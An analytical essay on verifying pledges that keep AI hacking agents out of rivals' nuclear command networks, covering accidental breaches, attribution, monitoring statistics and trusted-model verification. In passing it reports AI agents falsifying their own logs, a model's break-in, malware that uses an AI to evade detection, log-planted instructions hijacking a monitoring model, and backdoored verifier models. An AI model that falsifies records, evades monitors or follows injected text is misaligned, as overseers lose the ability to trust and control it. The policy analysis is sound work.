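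A simpler solution is to list the networks an agent may enter and block everything else. The rival then doesn't have to say which of its networks are nuclear, and the government doesn't have to guess. The agent would be less useful because it would have to ask before following an unexpected lead onto an unlisted network, but following such leads without asking is also how it could end up in a nuclear one. This fails only when an approved network has a nuclear role that the government doesn't know about, as with the satellite link that carries both air-defence messages and nuclear orders. The owner of such a link would have to disclose its nuclear role, move the nuclear traffic elsewhere, or accept that a rival trying to keep its promise might break in by mistake.

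## What happens after a breach that nobody ordered?

A government whose AI agent broke into a rival's NC3 by accident would still be responsible for the breach. But both governments might need days to establish that it was an accident, and the rival would have to act within hours of finding the agent.

In a hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed countries, North and South, have promised to stay out of each other's NC3 altogether. They are arguing about a border, but neither has put its nuclear forces on alert. At 2 a.m. an engineer in North notices something odd at a satellite ground station that carries ordinary military messages and serves as a backup route for nuclear orders.

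### The first day

A maintenance company's account is copying files. The engineer first has to find out whether this is an intrusion, since the company might be running a late update, or North's own security testers might be working without having told the night shift. It takes an hour to reach people who know, and both the company and the testers say the activity isn't theirs.

By 4 a.m. the defenders can see that whoever controls the account tries a command, reads the error and tries another within seconds, so the intruder is probably an AI agent. They still know little about who runs it, because governments and criminals can use the same models and the agent is sending its data to a rented computer in a third country. Firm attribution could take weeks. At 5 a.m. the president hears only that the agent probably belongs to South.

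North can investigate whether an attack is coming without knowing whose agent it is. Officers can send test messages over the other routes for nuclear orders and check whether South's submarines have left port. Suppose the president would normally put the chance of a nuclear attack that night at 1 in 10,000, and that finding such an agent is 50 times as likely on the night of an attack as on any other. The discovery raises the estimate to about 0.5%. Suppose also that South's forces are 20 times less likely to look quiet before an attack. If they do look quiet, the estimate falls to about 0.025%. In a serious crisis, when the president might start with an estimate of 1%, the same discovery would raise it to 34%, and quiet forces would lower it only to 2.5%.

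North must also decide what to do with the agent. Cutting the station off would stop the intrusion but remove a backup route, and that loss would help South if an attack really were coming. Watching the agent would reveal more about its purpose, but the agent might do damage in the meantime. The defenders decide to move nuclear traffic to another route and keep watching. Some generals want to send up an airborne command post as a precaution, which South could mistake for preparation to launch.

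At 8 a.m. North calls South, where the duty officer knows nothing about the breach. An army intelligence unit had told the agent to collect North's air-defence messages, and nobody in the unit knew that the station had a nuclear role. South's nuclear command checks its own operations and finds none against North, so at noon the foreign ministry sincerely but wrongly denies everything. When the army unit hears of the complaint that night and recognises the station, South has to withdraw its denial, and North has good reason to doubt the new explanation too.

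South would have done better to reply at noon that it did not know yet, had paused all its agents, and would call again at a fixed time. Anthropic's own records showed a break-in by one of its models, but the company took about seven months to find it, and a government with several secretive agencies might not be much faster.

### Who is responsible

The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the main rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as existing law. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ, such as an army unit, counts as an act of the state. Under Article 7, this is true even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it is acting in its official capacity.

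A state can be held responsible for acts it did not order. In 1929 a French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible for the killing of a French citizen, Jean-Baptiste Caire, by two officers who had tried and failed to extort money from him. The officers had no orders to kill him, but they used their official position and their barracks to do it.

The articles do not mention software. The natural reading is that an agent is a tool, so its actions are the conduct of the unit that launched it, much as the unit would be responsible for a missile that went off course. Comparing the agent to a disobedient soldier would lead to the same answer under Article 7. The law is less clear when a private company runs the agent.

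| Who runs the agent | Does the breach count as the state's? |
|---|---|
| A military unit | Yes, even if the agent exceeded its orders (Articles 4 and 7) |
| A contractor with legal power to do government work | Yes, if it was acting in that role (Articles 5 and 7) |
| A company that the government instructs or controls | Yes for the operation the government directed, but open to dispute if the agent went well beyond it (Article 8) |
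| A company running its own test | Generally no, unless the government adopts the act as its own (Article 11) |

In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States was not responsible for the crimes of Nicaraguan rebels merely because it had armed and financed them. To be responsible, it would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which they committed the crimes. A government could exploit this standard by leaving its riskiest spying to loosely supervised companies. A pledge could close this loophole by making each state responsible for any agent it runs, pays for or licenses.

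Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has taken a similar view of companies. In *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 quotes him as saying that OpenAI's management, not a group of AI agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A government that holds this view would find it awkward to blame its own agent for a breach.

South might plead *force majeure*, which can excuse a breach if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control made compliance materially impossible. The usual example is a storm that drives an aircraft across a border. South would struggle to argue that an agent's mistake qualifies, because South built the agent, chose where to send it and could have restricted it. After the incidents of 2026, South could hardly call such a mistake unforeseen.

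The lack of an order therefore does not excuse the breach. South would have to end the intrusion and make full reparation, which could include compensation and a formal apology. North could respond with proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending some other obligation to South, but these could not include force.

All this assumes the pledge is legally binding. If it is only a political promise, breaking it is not unlawful in itself, and North would need to show that the intrusion broke some other rule. That would be hard if the agent only copied files, because international law does not clearly forbid spying. The two governments could still write the same standard of responsibility into a political pledge.

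### Accidents and excuses

Governments have passed off deliberate intrusions as accidents before. In May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the United States said that a weather research aircraft had strayed when its pilot had trouble with the oxygen supply. Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot was alive and had admitted spying. In October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, another U-2 did stray over Soviet territory because of a navigational error. Khrushchev complained that it could easily have been taken for a nuclear bomber. John F. Kennedy explained the mistake and expressed regret, but Khrushchev had little evidence beyond Kennedy's word that the flight was accidental.

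A story can also be partly true. In February 2023 China said that a civilian weather balloon had drifted over the United States because of force majeure. American officials called it a spy balloon, though some reportedly came to think that winds had pushed it off its intended course. South's case is similar, since it meant to spy on North but not where its agent ended up.

One malfunction can end the pledge if states never forgive a breach, but if they forgive every breach that the intruder calls an accident, every cheat will make that claim. The repeated-game model shows what an inquiry would have to achieve to avoid both problems. Suppose accidents set off an alarm in 10% of years, and cheating raises that to 40%. In the table, a breach ends the pledge unless the victim excuses it.

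| Rule | Accidents excused | Deliberate breaches excused | Average life if nobody cheats | Largest gain the pledge survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse nothing | 0% | 0% | 10 years | 1.42 |
| Excuse everything called an accident | 100% | 100% | Unlimited | 0 |
| Poor inquiry | 80% | 80% | 50 years | 0.46 |
| Good inquiry | 80% | 20% | 50 years | 1.83 |

The good inquiry makes the pledge last longer, which gives states more reason to comply because cheating puts more years of restraint at risk. The poor inquiry makes cheating much more attractive than it would be if the states excused nothing. An inquiry that excuses 80% of accidents strengthens the incentive to comply only if it excuses fewer than about 38% of deliberate breaches.

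The parties could also limit how many intrusions a state may excuse as accidents. If an honest state has a 10% chance of an accident each year, it has less than a 1% chance of having one in three or more years out of five, so treating the third accident as deliberate would rarely punish an honest state. A cheat could still pass off two intrusions as accidents, which might be enough if it only needed access before a war.

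### Evidence that a cheat would not want to give

A government could pass a good inquiry only by doing something that is harder for a deliberate cheat than for an honest state. An apology does not qualify, because anyone can make one.

Prompt notice is evidence that a government did not order the breach, if it arrives before the victim has found anything. Suppose South's army unit had reviewed the agent's route at midnight, recognised the mistake and had its government call North. South would have given up access that North might not have noticed for years, and a government that wanted the access would be unlikely to do that. Notice is much weaker evidence after discovery, because the access is already lost.

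A cheating state could wait until its agent detected defenders closing in, then hurry to confess. North could make this harder by hiding its discovery for a few hours to see whether South called, but it might not dare to wait in a crisis. A cheating state could also confess to one foothold to protect another. It would lose less by either trick with AI, which makes a lost exploit easier to replace.

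An honest government has reasons to stay silent too. By reporting the breach, South would reveal that it was spying on North's air defences, and perhaps how. So the pledge would have to reward early notice. If North would discover only 30% of such breaches by itself, South would benefit from reporting one only if the penalty for a reported accident were less than 30% of the penalty for a concealed one.

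Help with removal is another useful signal. South could list every computer the agent entered, every password it took and anything it left behind. North's engineers would be foolish to run a removal program supplied by South, but they could check a list, especially if they kept some of their findings secret. Suppose the agent entered 12 computers, North has secretly identified three of them, and South leaves four off its list. If South chooses the four at random, there is about a 75% chance that North knows about at least one of them. If South were trying to deceive North, it would omit the computers where the intrusion was best hidden, so North would be less likely to catch the omission.

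The agent's logs could show what South had asked it to do and what it was looking for when it entered the station. But logs are easy to forge, and AI can quickly produce a convincing set. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records in 2026 without anyone asking them to.

The governments could guard against later forgery by depositing cryptographic fingerprints with a neutral party while their operations were under way. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. It reveals practically nothing about the contents, but an altered file produces a different code. After a breach, South would open the file for that operation, and inspectors would check it against the deposited code. A match would show that nobody had rewritten the orders or logs after the deposit, but not that the written order was the real one, because a cheat could record an innocent order and give the unit another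 by word of mouth.

Complete logs would also reveal South's methods and other targets. South might let a few outside experts read them on its premises, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. In a nuclear dispute, finding experts both governments trusted could take longer than reading the logs.

None of this evidence would be ready on the first morning. South could reassure North most quickly by stopping its agents and keeping its nuclear forces visibly quiet. These steps would make an attack look less likely. They would not prove that the breach was an accident, but that would matter less to North in the first few hours.

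### Who would answer the call

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The state that finds the interference must notify the other. The agreement has no end date, and China is not a party to it.

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a bilateral channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China called them the AI Dialogue. The United States said the next exchange was due "by November 2026", while China said "in November 2026".

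On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quoted his hope that it would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and let the two countries compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

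Neither government appears to have announced that the November exchange took place, although the leaders discussed AI on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

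The dialogue is also an odd forum for a nuclear matter. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first session, in September, was part of the two countries' trade talks. Trade and finance officials may have no authority to ask an army intelligence unit what its agents are doing. AsiaOne reports that the arms-control department of China's foreign ministry handles both AI and nuclear weapons, while the United States divides AI among several agencies.

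A military hotline might work better. Tianjiao Jiang proposes a dedicated one between the US and China for AI incidents, partly because one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and the other might mistake the response for an attack. As AsiaOne describes it, a government could use the line to tell its rival that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. South needed the last of these messages at noon. The hotline could fit within the memorandum on military crisis communications that, according to the Associated Press, the two governments agreed in September to sign.

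Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the existing military hotline is much use, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the balloon in February 2023. AsiaOne quotes her explanation that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer." Low-ranking officers have little freedom to act before then. In the invented case, a delay like that would have left North's president guessing for days.

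One refusal does not show that China would ignore a call about nuclear networks, where silence would be far more dangerous for China itself. But Freeman attributes the refusal to how the system works, which a new telephone would not change. The governments could instead agree in advance on a few messages that a duty officer may send without asking anyone, such as "we have received your report and are checking". A slow reply would be less alarming if they also agreed on what each will do while it waits, for instance isolate the affected network but leave its nuclear alert level unchanged.

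In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026), an American scholar of cyber conflict, treats these steps as confidence-building measures and thinks people should not judge them as arms control. Such measures are voluntary and non-binding. They help rivals communicate and make them less opaque to each other, and so might reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and channel have no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI.

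That is a fair standard for the channel. A call could stop North from mistaking a stray agent for the start of an attack, but it could not show whether South was lying, because South could also call after a breach it had ordered. The call would still give North a dated statement to compare with the logs later. A pledge would need the channel, which would be worth having even if there were no pledge.

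It would also need regular use. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which American and Soviet naval officers met every year to review dangerous encounters between their ships. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, also want the American and Chinese governments to get used to talking before an emergency. Cyber officers would find such meetings harder than naval officers did, because both crews in a near-collision already know it happened, while a cyber officer who discusses an intrusion may be revealing it for the first time. The two sides could start with a drill in which one reports an invented breach at 2 a.m. and both see how long it takes to reach someone who knows the answer.

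## Does AI-assisted defence make restraint easier to monitor?

AI-assisted defence should make it easier for a state to find intruders in its own NC3. It helps less with identifying them, and even less with working out what they wanted or convincing other governments. AI may do more for a restraint pledge by helping a state repair flaws, because repairs reduce what a rival can gain by cheating, even if the cheating goes undetected.

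To monitor a pledge, a state must detect an intrusion, attribute it, distinguish spying from preparation for an attack, and prove its case to others without exposing its own network. If it had an 80% chance of success at each task, independent of the others, it would complete all four 41% of the time. The intruder's purpose matters less under the stricter pledge, and if the state didn't have to determine it, the figure would be 51%.

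### Detecting an intrusion

Warning and launch networks should be easier to monitor than an office network. They presumably have few users and carry messages in fixed formats, so unusual activity stands out. People can't read every record such a network produces, but an AI model can, and it can investigate unusual activity immediately. If a maintenance account logs in at 3 a.m., the model can compare the login with the work schedule and check what the account did next. Some old equipment may keep too few records for this to work.

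Recognising a hidden program is harder. In 2025 Microsoft tested Project Ire, a prototype AI agent that takes a program apart and decides whether it is malicious. On a set of Windows drivers, it found 83% of the malicious files, and 98% of the files it flagged were malicious. Microsoft then gave it nearly 4,000 files that other automated tools had failed to classify. This time, 89% of the files it flagged were malicious, but it found only 26% of the malicious ones. Malware written for one particular warning network would probably be more like the second set.

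Complete records don't guarantee detection either, as Anthropic found when its first search of its models' transcripts missed a break-in.

Attackers can use AI to hide. In November 2025 Google described malware that used its Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code so that security software wouldn't recognise it. The malware was still being tested, and it could not have reached Gemini from an isolated network. An agent could also study a network's normal traffic and imitate it, or finish its work before anyone reads the alert. But an agent that tries hundreds of commands in an hour may stand out, because a maintenance engineer wouldn't work that way, and slowing it down would reduce its advantage over a human attacker.

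The monitoring system needs access to records from the whole network, which makes it a target, as SolarWinds' software was in 2020. If the monitor uses AI, an intruder could also plant text in a log that the model follows as an instruction.

### A thousand false alarms for each real one

Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if intrusions are rare. Suppose a network has a million sessions (connections from login to logout) a day and one hostile session every 100 days. Its detector catches 95% of hostile sessions and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless sessions. Over 100 days, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch 0.95 hostile sessions on average.

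| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 100 days | Real catches in 100 days | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 0.95 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | 0.95 | 90% |

Even cutting false alarms a hundredfold would leave only about 9% of alarms real. Catching more intruders hardly helps, because if a detector caught every hostile session at the original false-alarm rate, 999 of every 1,000 alarms would still be false.

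Monitoring could still work, because a thousand false alarms in 100 days is ten a day, and a competent team could investigate all of them. But at these rates an alarm by itself is almost no evidence of an intrusion, and a government that acted on one before investigating would nearly always be wrong.

However, the investigators need to be extremely reliable. In the baseline of the repeated-game model, there is a 2% chance of an alarm each year when both states comply. The detector above raises 3,650 false alarms a year. To stay within 2%, investigators could wrongly confirm only about one in 180,000 of them. With a hundredth as many false alarms, they could wrongly confirm about one in 1,800. AI that sorts alarms well could therefore help a pledge a great deal, even if most of the remaining alarms were false.

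A second check helps most when it uses different evidence from the first. If it passes 95% of real alarms and only one in 1,000 false ones, adding it to the original detector would leave about one false alarm for each real one. But if both checks use the same logs, they may make the same mistakes, and asking a second AI model to review the first one's conclusion may add very little.

Defenders can also set traps, such as an account that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. If staff use it by mistake once a year and 30% of intruders try it, the trap will miss most intruders, but just over half of its alarms will be real, so they are worth investigating.

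A long stay also gives defenders more opportunities to detect an intruder. A detector that catches 5% of a careful intruder's sessions has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60 sessions, if detections are independent. They may not be independent, because an intruder who has learned to look like a maintenance engineer will look like one in every session.

Monitoring would be harder in a crisis. Commanders would run extra tests and switch to backup routes, producing traffic unlike the data from quiet years that the detector was trained on. If false alarms rose tenfold, the team would have 100 a day to investigate just as its leaders wanted quick answers.

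### Working out who did it

Investigators attribute intrusions by comparing the code, servers, working hours and choice of targets with those of earlier cases. AI can search years of archives for a match in minutes and read notes in any language. It can also help intruders write new code for each operation, without the habits that exposed earlier intruders, or imitate another group's habits.

This kind of forgery predates AI-assisted hacking. In 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Some of its features pointed to North Korean hackers, but researchers showed that the attackers had forged one of the most persuasive clues. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

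Forgery makes a clue weaker evidence of who carried out an intrusion. Suppose investigators initially put the chance that the rival is responsible at 50%. They then find a coding habit that appears in 60% of the rival's intrusions and, by coincidence, in 3% of everyone else's. Their estimate should rise to 95%. If other intruders use AI to forge the habit in a fifth of their intrusions, it should rise only to 73%.

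AI companies have become a new source of evidence. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could see what the attackers typed as well as what reached the victims. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, mentions a more recent case in which Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked actor that had used Claude to collect material for targeting US naval forces and to research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals. A company may therefore detect preparations before an intrusion. But it won't see what a government does with its own model, and the governments most capable of reaching a rival's NC3 are likely to have one.

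The best evidence of whether a state is keeping its pledge may come from inside its hacking units' own networks. Dutch intelligence reportedly got into a Russian hacking group's systems in 2014 and watched it work, partly through a security camera in the corridor. A pledge that protects only NC3 would still allow this kind of spying. AI that makes break-ins easier could therefore help states monitor each other, although the evidence would be hard to publish without losing access.

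### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed on 18 September that the claim was false (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

In Schuler's summary of their story, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI to help write up the answer in the military's usual report format, which apparently made it look like checked intelligence. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying material and stopped the operation.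 One source said the episode "almost started a war".

That may be an exaggeration, and boarding a ship would not necessarily have led to fighting. The account relies on four anonymous sources. US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. People have produced false intelligence without AI, so the case doesn't show that AI makes such errors more common.

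It does show how a false accusation about NC3 could arise. One model could read the logs of a warning network and wrongly conclude that the rival has broken in. Another could turn that conclusion into a polished report, and by the time the report reaches the president, everyone may have forgotten that the accusation rests on one reading of the logs.

Reviewers may not catch the mistake. Research at the Wharton business school, reported by Defense One (2026), found that people using language models scrutinise the results less over time and rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The article also quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions.

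Stanislav Petrov's decision in September 1983 is the usual example of such intuition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts how the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, launched one after another. Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and did not pass it on, although procedure required him to. Satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Petrov later explained that a real attack would have begun with far more than five missiles, which is an argument from base rates.

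Writing for the European Leadership Network, Nikita Gryazin recommends that leaders at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the time and authority to disregard it. When an AI assessment supports an accusation that a state broke its pledge, someone who has not read the assessment should also examine the original logs.

### Spying or preparation for an attack?

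AI can speed up part of this task by helping engineers take apart any program an intruder has left behind and see what it does. A component that erases disks or falsifies radar data is strong evidence of planned sabotage. But the lack of such a component is only weak evidence of spying, because the intruder could send one later.

Investigators can also ask what the intruder would gain from the target. In 2024 American agencies judged that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage. They had found it in the networks of water, energy and transport organisations, some of which had little worth spying on. The group mostly used tools that were already on the victims' computers, so there was little malware to examine. It had kept its access to some networks for at least five years.

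This reasoning doesn't work as well for NC3, since almost any part of a warning or launch network is useful for both spying and sabotage. An intruder's location in the network might still be a clue, because an intruder on a server that stores old reports is more likely to be a spy than one on a device that only switches a transmitter on and off.

Autonomous intrusion agents could make an intrusion's purpose harder to determine. Engineers eventually worked out Stuxnet's purpose from its code. A general-purpose agent can use the same software to copy files or disable a machine, depending on its instructions, which may stay in the attacker's data centre. Defenders who caught the agent would learn what it had done so far, but not necessarily what its operators wanted it to do next.

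### Proving it to others

A state can leave a pledge without proving that its rival broke it. But it may want to convince the rival's leaders, who might not know what their own hackers have done, and its allies, who would otherwise think it left without cause.

Publishing evidence of an intrusion is likely to reveal how a state monitors its network. If North publishes a log showing that South's agent opened a file at 2:14 a.m., South learns that North records file access on that machine. Coe and Vaynman point to research on this "disclosure dilemma", in which revealing a rival's cheating can make later cheating harder to detect. Disclosure can also weaken other states' reasons to comply.

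AI could help North make its evidence safer to share with South. One model could remove details that reveal North's sensors, and another could try to locate the sensors from the edited file. North could keep editing until the second model failed. But South would keep the file, and a better model might be able to locate the sensors in five years.

AI also makes a denial more plausible. A government confronted with logs can say that a model fabricated them, and outsiders would struggle to rule that out. Evidence from a third party, such as the company whose servers the agent used, would be more persuasive. The company would have less reason to lie, and publishing its records would not expose North's NC3.

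### Repairs that work without catching anyone

A state can also make cheating less rewarding by repairing its own NC3, a strategy security specialists call denial. It can do this without detecting or identifying an intruder, persuading anyone, or getting the rival's cooperation.

In July 2025 Google said its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in the widely used database program SQLite that only attackers had known about. Other intelligence had suggested an attack was coming, and Google had the flaw fixed before anyone could use it. The attackers lost their exploit even though nobody had caught them in a victim's network.

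In the repeated-game model, the baseline pledge holds if the gain from cheating is no more than 2.29. If access to a rival's NC3 were worth 3, a state that was sure of getting in would cheat. If repairs halved its chance of success, the expected gain would fall to 1.5 and the pledge would hold.

Denial is less effective on its own. When cheating adds only two percentage points to the chance of an alarm, the limit on the expected gain is 0.15, and repairs would have to stop 95% of attempts to meet it. Fewer successful intrusions would still mean less harm, whether or not the pledge lasted.

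Fixing weak passwords and similar lapses would also prevent some breaches that nobody ordered, by keeping out agents that stray. If this cut the yearly chance of an alarm between complying states from 10% to 5%, the largest gain the pledge could survive would rise from 1.42 to 1.86.

Automated searches, however, have already found flaws in ordinary software much faster than maintainers can fix them, and many NC3 systems change slowly. If the owner of a warning network uses AI to look for flaws, it could end up with a long list of serious ones that it can't repair for years. That list would be among the most valuable things a rival could steal, so the owner would need to keep it off the networks it describes.

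### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own nuclear forces to see whether the safeguards against mistaken, accidental or unauthorised use still work. The United States set up such a review in 1990 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress required another in 2021. Governments keep most of the findings secret.

In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other participants at a meeting near Rome called on all nuclear-armed states to carry out these reviews, to make nuclear forces less vulnerable to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI". *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), their non-binding statement known as the Rome Declaration, also urges states to prevent cyber operations against NC3. This amounts to a call for a restraint pledge, but the declaration doesn't say whether spying counts or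 how anyone would check compliance.

A government can carry out the recommended reviews on its own, whereas a restraint pledge needs a rival to take part. Gryazin suggests that reviewers ask whether someone could corrupt an AI system's inputs or outputs, whether it is clear who is responsible, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. Gryazin also wants states to repeat the reviews as the technology changes. That seems especially important for finding vulnerabilities, since a search with a better AI model may show that a network is much weaker than it appeared a few months earlier.

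A government that first searched its NC3 with AI after a pledge took effect might find footholds that had been there for years and treat them as new violations. Two rivals could avoid this by completing their searches before the pledge began, or by agreeing on a period in which each could quietly remove old footholds without penalty.

Each government could also tell the other that it had completed a review, without sharing the results. The rival would learn only that intrusion had probably become harder. This would be useful for denial, but it would not show whether the reviewing state had stayed out of the rival's NC3.

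### Why inspections could expose too much

In theory, inspectors could check a cyber pledge by looking for evidence that the suspect had attacked the victim's NC3, either in the suspect's hacking units or in the NC3 itself, but both are among the most secret places in any state.

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare mainly because it is hard to make an agreement transparent enough to give cheaters a high enough chance of being caught without revealing so much that the inspecting side gains a large military advantage. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states will not reach a deal, even if both would be better off with one.

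In one example from the repeated-game model, South would gain 2 by breaking into North's NC3, which is below the baseline limit of 2.29, so it complies. The two countries then agree to joint inspections of North's NC3. The inspections double the added chance that cheating causes an alarm, from 30% to 60%, which raises the limit to 4.58. But they also show South's inspectors how the network fits together. An intrusion using that knowledge would be worth 5, so South would cheat, although it would have complied without the inspections.

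Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three historical cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it thought the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. By their account, Iraq had no banned weapons to hide, but its obstruction sustained suspicion and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could count by itself, and accepted inspections only when they revealed little else.

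The main success of interwar arms control was a limit on large warships, which Coe and Vaynman say states could check reliably through espionage. But the United States reportedly missed most of Japan's violations, and spies would probably miss many more if the violations involved software.

Better technology may not remove the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to proposed limits on AI training, and points out that tools which extract more evidence of cheating from inspection data can also extract more secrets. The inspected state then restricts the data, the other state becomes less certain of its compliance, and the other state's politicians demand more access. Daley proposes "filterability", which means the inspected state can check exactly what the inspectors collected and kept.

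Daley also stresses that governments decide politically how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

### A model that reports only a verdict

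An AI model might reduce the trade-off if both states trusted it to examine their secrets and report only a conclusion. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for people and companies that don't trust each other. The parties agree on a model, a question, the form of the data and a short list of permitted answers. The model must not retain the data, and only the answer may leave the machine. In one example, a regulator learns only whether a company is storing private data unsafely.

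North and South could use such a machine once a month. North would enter a list of its NC3 systems, and South would enter records of its hacking operations. The machine would return "yes" if any operation had touched a listed system. Neither country would have to show the other what it had entered.

If the records were simple lists of addresses, the two countries could use private set intersection instead of an AI model. This established cryptographic method finds matches between two secret lists, with mathematical guarantees that no language model can offer. A model would be useful for messier material, such as when one country has a network diagram and the other has an agent's working notes, though Shumailov and colleagues accept that the guarantees would be weaker.

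There was little evidence at the time that models were capable enough. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised only 14% of the correct solutions to a simple graph-colouring puzzle. Models have improved enormously since then, so ability is probably no longer the main obstacle.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, have built a working version. They ran small language models in a sealed area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. In one test, a user tried to extract sensitive details from someone else's document. When the questions were hostile, the undefended models revealed these details 57–100% of the time. Extra training and a second model that checked each answer cut this to about 1%, though indirect questions still worked up to 5% of the time. These are minimum figures because they cover only details that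 an automated tool had marked as sensitive. A machine that could answer only "yes" or "no" would leak much less.

Even yes-or-no answers could reveal a protected system's address if South could enter invented operations. It could enter operations covering half of all possible addresses, use the answer to tell which half contained the system, and then repeat the process with that half. Finding one protected system among a million addresses would take about 20 answers. To prevent this, the two countries would have to limit the number of questions or make South commit to its records before asking any.

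Each side would also have reasons to distrust the model. Its developer might have trained it to output "no" whenever a certain phrase appeared. Both sides could examine a public model, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that a cheater could also practise on it privately until they found inputs that fooled it. Honest mistakes could do as much damage. If South ran 3,000 operations a year and the model wrongly flagged one in 1,000, there would be three false accusations a year, so a "yes" should lead to an inquiry rather than end the pledge.

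The hardware is no easier to trust. Duddu and He assume that every party trusts the chip's manufacturer, and they leave out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things such as a chip's timing or power use. China and the United States would probably not agree on a manufacturer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in one of its chips, and Nvidia denied the allegation. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip that contains only the agreed model. The parties could X-ray it to compare it with the blueprints, run it in a cage that blocks radio signals, and switch it off to erase its memory.

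Nuclear inspectors have used instruments that reveal only what they need to know. Fujimoto and Benz describe equipment that measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Experts on both sides could check the measurements against known physics. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI, and say that a computing system trusted by every country would be unprecedented.

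Incomplete inputs may be the biggest problem. A government that had deliberately broken into its rival's NC3 would leave that operation out of its records, and even a perfect model on perfect hardware would then output "no". North could also leave out systems to keep them secret, and an intrusion into one of those would go unnoticed.

The machine could still detect accidental breaches. If South's agent had strayed into North's ground station, South would have a record of the operation but would not know that the station had a nuclear role. South would therefore have no reason to omit the record, and the comparison would reveal the breach. South could also use the machine to check its planned targets before an operation. The method would therefore work best for governments trying to keep their promise.

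### When a search finds nothing

Suppose North thinks there is a 50% chance that South has a hidden foothold in North's launch network. North runs an AI search that would find such a foothold 80% of the time, and the search finds nothing. North should lower its estimate to about 17%. If a second, equally good search using entirely different methods also found nothing, the estimate should fall to about 4%. Repeating the first search would help much less, since it would probably miss the same foothold again.

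A clean search result covers only North's own network on the day of the search. South might have tried to get in and failed, left the week before, or be waiting inside a supplier until a crisis. In each case the search would find nothing, even though South had not shown the restraint it promised.
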